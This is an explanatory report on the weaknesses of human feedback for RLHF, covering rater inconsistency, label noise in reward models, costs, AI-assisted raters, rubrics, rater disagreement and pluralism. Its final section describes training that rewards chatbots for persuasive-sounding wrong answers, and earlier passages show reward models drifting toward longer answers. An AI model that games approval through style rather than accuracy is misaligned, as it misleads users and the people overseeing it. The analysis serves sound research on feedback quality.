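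RLHF datasets rarely include deliberate repeats, which are needed to test whether raters would make the same choice again. But Ghafouri and colleagues found accidental repeats in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They identified 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each pair rated by the same person. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

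In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the exchange was word-for-word the same, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54.

Ghafouri and colleagues think these cases have different causes. They put 25 of the 44 in a category where raters have little or no opinion, as with a greeting, but still have to enter a number. They put another 14 in a category where people form a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so the neutral answer about West can seem balanced one day and evasive another. They assigned the categories partly based on what the exchanges were about, so the split is a matter of interpretation.

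Scoring answers out of 100 is also a demanding test of consistency, because a rater's idea of what deserves a 50 can drift without changing which of two answers they prefer. Most RLHF data consists of such comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They doubt that people have stable preferences on contested questions of value, and argue that inattention cannot explain all the inconsistencies because they persisted among people who passed attention checks.

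More ratings would average out the inconsistency if it were random, but in PluriHarms the more consistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable ratings make the average more permissive. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The more consistent raters were not necessarily right about the harm, and the researchers leave open whether removing ratings this way would produce a better reward model.

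### What noisy labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much unreliable labels degrade a reward model. The experiment used about 160,000 comparisons and two language models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu flipped a random share of the labels, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one, and trained reward models on the altered data.

The strength of the signal was the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a separate test set. Wu halved this gap by flipping 16.3% of the labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Accuracy barely changed, falling by 0.9 percentage points for the smaller model when 10% of the labels were flipped.

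The Bradley-Terry formula shows how random label errors can shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing the model's accuracy. Suppose again that seven raters in ten prefer answer A, so that the best-fitting gap is 0.85. If 30% of the labels flip at random, the share favouring A becomes 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the best-fitting gap falls to the natural logarithm of 0.58/0.42, or 0.32. Answer A still scores higher, so the model's accuracy on this pair is unchanged.

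| Labels flipped at random | Best-fitting gap in the example | Accuracy lost by Wu's smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | None |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.49 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.32 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Smaller gaps do real damage only if the reward model also ranks answers differently. If every gap shrank by half, a developer could restore the balance by halving β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Wu also tested whether the rankings changed. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and for each prompt Wu took the answer that each reward model scored highest. Wu then scored these answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. Their advantage over a randomly chosen answer shrank as Wu flipped more labels, and disappeared at 50%.

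The reward models' scores for the answers they picked kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, even at 50%, because the best of 64 scores cannot be lower than the best of the first 32. A developer who watched only those scores would not see that choosing among more answers had stopped helping.

Label noise also made the reward models rely more on answer length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. With 50% flipped, the labels carry no information about quality, but the ranking still correlated somewhat with length. Training a policy against such a model would reward longer answers, whether or not any rater wanted them.

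The effect of labeling errors depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal almost disappeared, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Raters are most likely to be unsure about pairs with small gaps, so real errors may do more damage than random flips at the same rate.

These experiments are about unreliable labels. Neither measure would reveal a systematic error like the one about the lease, because the reward model would still predict the raters' labels well.

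### Questions without a known answer

Researchers choose tasks for these studies partly because someone can check the answers. The answer to each physics question is a number or a formula, and Chandra and colleagues advised their contributors to publish important new results instead of submitting them as test problems. When there is no answer to check against, researchers can still measure whether judges agree with one another and with their own earlier verdicts, but judges who share a systematic error can pass both tests.

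The 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues left as uncertain are closer to this situation. Experts disagreed on some, and others needed knowledge the team lacked. Uncertainty was especially common in engineering and the humanities, where reviewers could neither confirm nor reject about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers to questions that failed the first check. A rater in an RLHF project would still have to pick one answer over another, and nobody could say how often the choice was right.

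## Can more money, time or raters fix the feedback?

A developer who distrusts raters' choices can pay for better ones by asking more people, giving each of them longer or hiring specialists. According to the fifth premise of the argument against scaling human feedback, this does not remove the errors. Casper and colleagues make the weaker claim that the trade-off between cost and quality is inherent. Budgets are limited, so money spent on one improvement can't be spent on another.

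### What a fixed budget buys

The cost of a set of ratings is a product of four numbers:

cost = examples × ratings per example × hours per rating × hourly pay

Hourly pay varies widely. People who rate Google's AI products said that pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", according to a newspaper report reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed a median advertised rate of $50 on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $90 for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. For law, the typical rate ranges from $20 on one platform to $141 on another. But pay is only a loose guide to expertise. Joan Kinyua, a worker, told GIJN, a network of investigative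 journalists, that annotators with PhDs "get paid like everybody else".

The time per rating depends on the task. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers checked an average of about 25 single factual sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people with at least a master's degree compared pairs of long research reports and were encouraged to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. A lawyer might need three hours to read a 90-page lease and judge two answers about it.

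With these figures, $100,000 would buy any one of the following:

| Raters and task | Pay per hour | Time per rating | Ratings per example | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists checking sentences | $16 | 2.4 minutes | 1 | 156,250 |
| Generalists checking sentences | $16 | 2.4 minutes | 5 | 31,250 |
| Specialists comparing reports | $90 | 12 minutes | 3 | 1,851 |
| Lawyers judging answers about leases | $141 | 3 hours | 1 | 236 |

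The table covers only wages, not recruitment, training or platform fees. The dataset in the first row is about the size of the one Wu used to train reward models. The dataset in the last row is tiny by comparison, and it still relies on a single lawyer's opinion of each lease.

A budget for training data is often better spent on one rating for each of many examples than on five ratings for each of a few. A reward model generalizes across similar examples, so random errors in their ratings partly cancel out even if each example is rated only once. Repeated ratings are more useful when the developer needs to know that a particular label is right, as in a test set, or wants to find examples people disagree on.

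### When extra raters help

Suppose five raters judge the same sentence, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For raters who are right 75% of the time, the three terms are about 0.26, 0.40 and 0.24, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. For raters who are right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. With enough independent voters, the majority is almost certain to be right if each voter is more likely right than wrong, and almost certain to be wrong if each is more likely wrong than right. With 101 raters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

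Real raters fell well short of this ideal in an experiment by Jain and colleagues, who recruited 475 people to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, almost exactly the figure in the calculation above, but the majority was right only 80.6% of the time. Taking the majority view removed about a fifth of the errors, whereas with independent raters it would have removed more than half.

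Uneven difficulty can produce such a shortfall even when raters don't share any mistakes. If raters always judged half the sentences correctly and guessed on the other half, they would be right 75% of the time on average. The majority would also be right 75% of the time, however many people voted, because raters already agree on the right answer for the first half, and a majority of random guesses is no more accurate than a single guess.

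Adding raters helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on the 70% of sentences that are easy, and 40% of the time on the 30% that are misleading. The average is again 75%. A majority of five is right on 99% of the easy sentences but only 32% of the misleading ones, or 79% overall, close to what Jain and colleagues found. With 101 raters, the total falls to about 71%, below a single rater's 75%, because the majority is almost always wrong about the misleading sentences.

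This mixture is invented, and others would also fit. But there is direct evidence that difficulty is uneven. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 165 US crowdworkers disagreed more about texts that had also divided other people. Two randomly drawn labels were 10 percentage points more likely to differ for those texts than for texts on which the other people had been unanimous.

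Jain and colleagues' scoring rules may also explain part of the shortfall. Raters could call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source, and the researchers counted the last three as "inaccurate". Two raters could therefore agree on the facts but have one answer counted as accurate and the other as inaccurate.

A developer can also pay for one or two cheap ratings of every example and send only the disputed ones to specialists. In the lease example, a seven-to-three split would be a good reason to call a lawyer. But if all ten raters had stopped reading at page 12, their agreement would have seemed to show that no lawyer was needed.

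### What different kinds of feedback record

Raters can also give more information about each output. This costs money because it takes them longer. Casper and colleagues discuss five kinds of feedback, which would look like this for the lease:

| Feedback | What the rater does | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks answer A or B | Quick | Omits how much better the chosen answer is |
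| Score | Marks each answer out of 10 | Records strength of preference | People use the scale differently |
| Label | Ticks "correct" or "incorrect" | Quick | The right label may not be on the list |
| Correction | Adds the missing schedule to answer A | Shows what a better answer contains | Takes effort and skill |
| Written comment | Explains that answer A overlooks page 71 | Identifies the fault | Hard to convert into a reward |

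Comparisons record which option a rater prefers but not by how much, as an example from Casper and colleagues shows. Option A is always worth 1 to raters, while option B is worth 10 in the 40% of cases where they notice its merit and 0 otherwise. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons because a 1-to-0 win counts as much as a 10-to-1 loss.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that 60% gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If a policy starts out choosing each option half the time and is trained on this lead with β = 0.1, it ends up choosing A about 98% of the time. Its choices then average about 1.05 on the raters' own scores, whereas always choosing B would average 4.

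Scores could let the right answer about the lease win in the same way. Suppose the three raters who chose answer B had found page 71 and gave A 0 out of 10 and B 10. The other seven give A 7 and B 5. Answer B then averages 6.5 and answer A 4.9, although A wins the comparisons seven to three.

Scores favour option B only if raters notice its merit often enough. If they noticed it in only 8% of cases, B's average score would be 0.8, and scores, like comparisons, would favour A. Scoring also takes more mental effort than comparing, and Casper and colleagues report that scores are less consistent between raters and more affected by the order in which raters see the examples. One compromise is to have raters show on a slider how strongly they prefer one output, but interpreting the results requires a more complicated model of how each person answers.

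Some developers now collect several kinds of feedback at once. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors for OpenAI who read real ChatGPT users' prompts, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise a set of possible replies. Writing the summary should make it harder to rate a reply without reading the request, but it also takes time they could have spent checking the reply.

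### What cheap collection brings

Developers often pay raters per example, which rewards speed and, Casper and colleagues warn, gives raters a reason to cut corners. Lv and colleagues also paid per pair of reports, but they set the rate so that a rater who spent the expected time reading would earn more than the local minimum wage. They flagged any pair judged in under three minutes and limited each rater to 30 pairs a day. One pair in twenty had a known answer, and raters who scored below 80% on those had to stop and retrain. These precautions all cost money or slow down the work.

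Leaving out long conversations also saves reading time, but the policy then gets little feedback on how it behaves after the first few exchanges. Companies can collect feedback from their users for free, but Casper and colleagues note that it may be biased, or that people may deliberately submit harmful ratings.

Paid raters can do this too. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had worked for various AI companies admitted to choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. Random choices would mostly weaken the signal, as in Wu's experiments with flipped labels, but if enough people deliberately picked the worst output, they could reverse a close result.

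Developers may not know who their raters are. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for annotation platforms such as Outlier. The platforms pay according to local wages, so someone in a poorer country can earn more through a European's account. The buyer may be a good rater, but someone else will have passed any skill test the platform set.

### Raters who use chatbots

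Raters can also save time by giving the work to an AI. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* describes signs of ChatGPT in the summaries. The researchers estimated that AI had done 33% to 46% of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*.

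Newer evidence suggests that the problem has lasted. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, though this does not show how many workers use AI. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the surveyed researchers admitted to using AI to answer parts of the survey.

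Better-paid projects have the same problem. Cox spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said that people had lost their work for using AI. The instructions for contractors who check other people's work forbid AI detectors as unreliable, so they look for signs such as repetitive words and suspiciously fast work. Nearly all of this evidence concerns written text, and a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then selects that answer leaves much less evidence.

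Raters who consult a chatbot may not give worse ratings individually. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, an AI rater with a search engine judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, well above the average person, although an ordinary chatbot might do worse. But if five raters consult the same chatbot, their ratings are no longer independent. The developer pays for five opinions and gets something closer to one, so a majority vote can no longer correct the chatbot's mistakes.

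### Rubrics and AI raters

If raters are going to ask an AI anyway, a developer can openly use one as the rater and spend the money on rubrics that tell it what to look for. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to a question, usually with a weight for each. The AI checks an answer against every criterion, and the weighted average of the results becomes the reward.

In the Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), 科技迷M (2026) reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to define good work. Software can often be tested automatically, but no objective test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. One former journalist joined a project in which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria, or rubrics, and each task took a few hours. At three hours per task and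 $45 an hour, the starting rate in the job advertisement that first caught her attention, $100,000 would pay for about 740 rubrics. But an AI can apply each rubric to thousands of answers during training without taking any more human time.

For the lease, a rubric might give 3 points for citing the clause on page 12 and 5 for explaining that a late payment cancels the right to leave. Answer A would get 3 out of 8 and answer B full marks. If the person writing the rubric had stopped reading at page 12, it would contain only the first criterion, and both answers would get full marks. Developers therefore still need an expert, but for each question instead of each answer.

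General rubrics, which apply the same criteria to every question, avoid even that cost. Lv and colleagues tested how well they work. At least three people judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and the majority's choice became the standard. The researchers then measured how often cheaper methods preferred the same report in a held-out set, where guessing would give 50%:

| Method | Agreement with the majority of experts |
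|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 choosing between the reports | 59.9% |
| Rubric written by GPT-5 for each question | 60.8% |
| Rubric from a model trained on experts' choices | 65.7% |

Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical ceiling, but the true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because a majority of three is more stable than one person's opinion. The pairs were also unusually difficult, because the researchers had first removed reports with obvious faults. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three earlier projects that trained language models with RLHF.

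Using the trained model's rubrics as a reward raised a research agent's score on a benchmark of research reports from 41.8 to 49.3, while general rubrics raised it only to 42.9. Another AI model did the scoring, so the gain doesn't establish that people would find the reports better. Agreement with the experts doesn't establish that the reports are accurate either, because ten to fifteen minutes is enough to read two reports and form a preference, but hardly enough to check their sources.

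AI raters already look like good substitutes for crowdworkers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that language models agreed with the study's human annotators about as often as those annotators agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed with them less. But the models' agreement with people also fell on tasks where people disagreed, so replacing crowdworkers with AI saves money but doesn't resolve the cases that are hard to judge.

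### Which errors money can remove

Money helps most with carelessness and haste, because it can pay for the kind of coaching that Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters. More time alone may help less. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, in which people had unlimited time to find faults in AI-written summaries and still missed over half of the critical errors. However much time people have, they stop when they think they have finished. Paying them for each error they found might have worked better.

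Expertise is harder to buy. At $90 an hour, a specialist costs $720 for a full day, so $100,000 would pay for 138 judgements that each take a day. This would cover problems like those in *TheoPhysEval*, but the specialists who wrote that test made mistakes in their own solutions. Hiring a second specialist helps if the first made an algebra mistake, but much less if both learned the same wrong assumption. Zhai and colleagues also had nobody with the right knowledge for some of the questions they left as uncertain.

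When human judgement fails, a developer can sometimes pay to test an idea and see what happens. The research ideas that Si, Hashimoto and Yang studied took 103 hours each to carry out, which would cost $9,270 at the same hourly rate, so the whole budget would test ten ideas. Carrying out the ideas revealed problems that reviewers of the proposals had missed. A developer can't get this feedback quickly for long-term economic policy, because its effects take years to appear however much raters are paid.

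## What is lost when feedback comes from few people or few kinds of example?

A developer with a fixed budget must also choose which examples people label and who labels them. Both choices trade variety against efficiency. With 10,000 labels, a developer could collect 1,000 on each of ten kinds of question, or ten on each of 1,000 kinds. The second option covers more of the situations a chatbot will face, but ten labels give only a rough idea of what people prefer for each kind of question.

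The choice of raters involves a similar trade-off. Suppose 80% of a narrow pool would choose answer A, compared with 60% of a more varied pool. The majority vote of seven raters would match what most of their pool prefers 97% of the time in the narrow pool, but only 71% of the time in the varied one. Reaching 95% in the varied pool would take about 65 raters. Feedback from the narrow pool costs less because its members agree more, so fewer raters are needed, even if people outside the pool don't share their view.

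### Choosing which examples to label

A label adds little if the reward model could already predict it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information a label gives about the gap between two answers' scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the rater picks the first answer. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so one label on an evenly matched pair gives about as much information as five on a lopsided one. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore recommend asking about pairs whose winner is still in doubt. They would skip a pair once the plausible range for the gap lies entirely on one side of zero, even if the range is wide.

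*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) matched the results of ordinary training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. A language model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer would win in each possible pair, and the system requested a label for the pair on which their predictions varied most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, for example, the system would select "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison over "positive" and "Positive sentiment".

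Part of this gain came from updating the policy continually as labels arrived, which helped even when the system chose pairs at random. The "rater" was a reward model trained on human feedback, so all the labels reflected a single standard. The 1,000-fold saving at a million labels is the researchers' extrapolation.

Other results are less encouraging. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found no significant benefit on real human data, probably because its uncertainty estimates were poor. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that only three of five ways of estimating uncertainty beat random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no advantage from a method that took 20 times as long per training cycle. But that method picked pairs with a large predicted gap, which is nearly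 the opposite of what Zhao and Jun recommend. The study also used AI judges and fairly small models, so its result is stronger evidence against that one method than against the whole approach.

Selecting pairs to label by the reward model's uncertainty fails when the model is confidently wrong. A model trained on raters who stopped at page 12 of the lease might give answer A a 95% chance of winning, so the system would be unlikely to select that pair for labeling. But a property lawyer's label would be very informative, because the training penalty would be 3.0 if the lawyer chose answer B, compared with 0.05 for answer A.

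Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers about leases and can afford to have a lawyer label 100 of them. The reward model ranks 700 pairs correctly and with confidence. It is unsure about 200 and gets half of them wrong, and it confidently ranks the last 100 the wrong way round. The developer could also select adversarially, by searching for answers that the reward model scores highly but a second check rates as poor. In this example, half of the pairs that the search flags are real mistakes:

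| Selection | Confident and right | Unsure | Confident and wrong | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| By uncertainty | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Adversarial | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Selecting the pairs a reward model is least certain about finds more of its mistakes than random selection, but misses the ones it makes confidently. Adversarial selection finds those only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes training a policy to write answers that one reward model scores high and another scores low. If both models learned from raters who never reached page 71, both would score answer A higher and the search would miss the problem. A developer therefore has reason to send some randomly chosen pairs to a specialist, even if most of those labels are unnecessary.

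### Small datasets and similar answers

A carefully chosen dataset can work even when it is very small. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, cite research in which about 1,000 selected examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which much larger amounts of preference data brought only insignificant gains. A small dataset may be enough when a model already has the relevant knowledge and only has to learn how to present it. But each expert's judgement matters more when there are fewer examples.

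A large dataset can also be narrow if the answers that people choose between are too alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, no rater can express a preference for a religious reply, however varied the raters are.

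Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the replies people chose varied widely between traditional and secular values. The 21 language models they tested wrote almost entirely secular replies in English. When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Models trained on these more varied replies could learn either set of values, but models trained on replies drawn in the usual way barely changed. An AI judge both labelled the replies and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models could learn the preferences but doesn't show whether people liked the resulting models.

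### How much do raters agree?

Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from early RLHF projects. These rates are now mainly of historical interest, and they mix agreement between raters with agreement between raters and researchers. OpenAI had also selected raters who agreed with its researchers. About half of its raters were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and about half were aged 25 to 34. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's public dataset from the same period contains 169,352 comparisons by only 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Only one person judged each prompt, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often the raters would have disagreed.

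A newer dataset allows that test. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) had five people compare each AI-written line of dialogue with a professional writer's line. All five gave the same rating on about a quarter of the items. Average agreement was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The raters scored similarity and reasonableness instead of choosing a favourite, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

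Specialists can also disagree about the quality of a response. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists separately scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores, roughly the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56.

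Disagreement was especially large on some of the most dangerous topics. Scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, the same as on those that risked reinforcing hallucinations, and by 0.57 on those that risked supporting self-harm. The average for responses about ADHD was 0.46.

Reliability was lowest for how well a response made clear the limits of what a chatbot can do. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A rated 4. In interviews, Expert C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

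The interviews also showed broader differences in the experts' priorities. Expert A put avoiding harm first, Expert B cared most about whether a user would go on to seek help, and Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies, and that an average of the three scores does not represent the judgement of any of the experts.

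The study has only three raters. Each scored every response once, so the study cannot show how consistent each rater was. Reliability also falls when the responses are similar in quality, and the average deviations of about half a point seem less alarming than the reliability figures. Most RLHF data records which of two responses is better, and a strict rater and a lenient one might still agree on that. The interviews came after the scoring, so some of the explanations may be rationalisations.

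Recruiting raters from different demographic groups captures only some of the disagreement among people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of AI answers on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. But agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a few people from a group cannot represent everyone in it.

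### What a single reward does with disagreement

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A, by 1 point, and 40% strongly prefer answer B, by 5 points. A majority vote picks A, but averaging picks B, because the average preference for A over B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 points. Ordinary RLHF on comparisons behaves like the majority vote, so the policy may give answer A almost every time, even to people who strongly prefer B.

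Averaging assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's, and it rewards exaggeration. If A's supporters also claimed a preference of 5, A would win by 1 point. A developer could instead protect whichever group stands to lose most, which here means choosing B. Each rule involves a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from the ratings.

A vote can exaggerate disagreement when a prompt has several acceptable answers, a case *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws attention to. Even if everyone would be content with either of two answers, a 60–40 split trains the reward model to score the less popular one lower, and the policy may stop giving it.

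Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings, using several rules for handling disagreement among raters. Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity about 45% more than taking the majority view did. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed worked worst, partly because it removed about 85% of the answers. Keeping every individual rating worked slightly better than averaging, but it also gave the model about three times as many labels. An AI model scored the toxicity, and a less toxic model does not necessarily represent people more fairly.

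### Modelling raters separately

Developers can avoid forcing everyone into one reward. The cheapest way to treat raters differently is to give each of them a reliability number, k:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

A careless rater gets a k near 0, so their choices barely affect the scores. But all the raters still share one set of scores, and someone who consistently holds a minority view can look as unreliable as someone who clicks at random.

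Training a separate reward model for each group avoids this. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports a test of such a method on 60 simulated raters, some of whom preferred concise answers, some detailed and some technical. The researchers had programmed these groups in advance, whereas real groups overlap and somebody has to decide which ones count. Each model also has fewer labels to train on, so a developer who divides 10,000 labels evenly among ten groups has only 1,000 for each model.

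Modelling individuals requires even more data. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model score business proposals as each of nine experts would, using a few examples from each. Even the best method for each expert exactly matched only 23% to 46% of that expert's scores. For one method, adding the expert's own scoring criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. Experts may rely on knowledge they cannot put into words, and these experts wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals. The language model was small, so a stronger one might do better.

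Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin, and keeping each approach's scores separate. The operator of a crisis line could then give more weight to the approach that suits its callers. A general chatbot is harder to train this way, because it may be unclear whether the next user is curious or in danger.

### Mistakes and differences in values

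The seven raters who chose answer A about the lease were wrong, and showing them page 71 should change their minds. The three psychiatrists might still disagree about reminders even if they were fully informed. If so, there is no single true quality that the reward model could get wrong.

Confusing the two kinds of disagreement can lead a developer to the wrong remedy. A developer who mistook the lease dispute for a difference in values might build a separate reward model for people who stop at page 12, which would preserve their mistake. One who treated Expert C's standard as a mistake might coach all three psychiatrists until they agreed. The psychiatrists' measured reliability would rise, but only because one defensible view had disappeared. Some ratings fit neither description because, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, the rater may have no stable preference.

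The distinction is harder to draw on hard tasks because the relevant facts are often missing. Expert B worried that a safe but cold response would make someone close the chat and never try again. Researchers could test that prediction by following users over time. Jafari and colleagues argue that discussion cannot resolve the psychiatrists' disagreement, but better evidence might resolve part of it. That evidence would not determine how to weigh users who leave without help against users who come to rely on a chatbot too much.

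### Should a developer use a narrow pool?

The case for a narrow, trained pool is strongest when a question has a right answer. A developer who wants to know whether the tenant may leave early needs people who will read and understand the lease's schedule, and a wider range of opinions can't replace that. Training also helps, as it did for the raters whom Stiennon and colleagues coached. Written instructions make the standard explicit, so outsiders can criticise it. Without instructions, a varied pool produces a standard that nobody chose. Wider recruitment can also bring in prejudices that a developer would not want to reward.

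The case against a narrow pool of raters is that agreement among them is poor evidence that they are right or that other people share their values. Jafari and colleagues warn that longer training can make experts conform to one another, so their ratings no longer reflect independent judgement. Casper and colleagues cite research that found more political bias in ChatGPT models after RLHF. The cause is unclear, but they suggest that selecting raters who agreed with researchers is a possible source of bias. A narrow pool may also never reveal it if 40% of users strongly prefer the answer that the pool rejected.

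In the lease example, a developer could ask property lawyers whether the tenant is legally allowed to leave, and ask a wide range of tenants how cautious they want the advice to be. The psychiatrists' harm scores are harder to split into separate questions, because each score combines a prediction of what a user will do with a judgment about which risks are worth taking.

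## Why does training reward outputs that only look good?

Even well-chosen raters approve some wrong answers. The fourth premise of the argument against scaling human feedback is that optimisation makes those answers more common. Whether this happens depends on how much more approval a chatbot can gain by being right than by only seeming right.

Suppose a chatbot answers half of its questions correctly. Raters approve 90% of its right answers. They approve 30% of its wrong answers when it writes plainly, but 70% when it writes persuasively, with confident wording and a tidy structure. The numbers are invented, but they make the comparison easy to follow:

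| Chatbot | Right answers | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% |
| Persuasive | 50% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80% |
| Plain and more accurate | 60% | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66% |
| Plain and much more accurate | 83% | about 80% |

The change of style raises approval by 20 points without making any more answers correct. Getting ten more answers right in every hundred raises a plain chatbot's approval by only six points, so it has to be right about 83% of the time to match the persuasive one. Once the chatbot is persuasive, raising its accuracy from 50% to 60% lifts approval only from 80% to 82%, because raters already approve most of its wrong answers.

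### Why harder tasks make it worse

Persuasion only helps with wrong answers, so it is worth more when the chatbot makes more mistakes. With the same approval rates:

| Right answers | Approval gained by persuasion | Extra accuracy needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 points | 7 points |
| 50% | 20 points | 33 points |
| 20% | 32 points | 53 points |

Accuracy is also harder to improve on a hard task, and raters are likely to miss more of the plain errors. If they approved half of those errors, ten more right answers in every hundred would raise the approval rate by only four points.

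The chatbot needs no intention to mislead anyone, because training favours the persuasive style simply for its higher average score.

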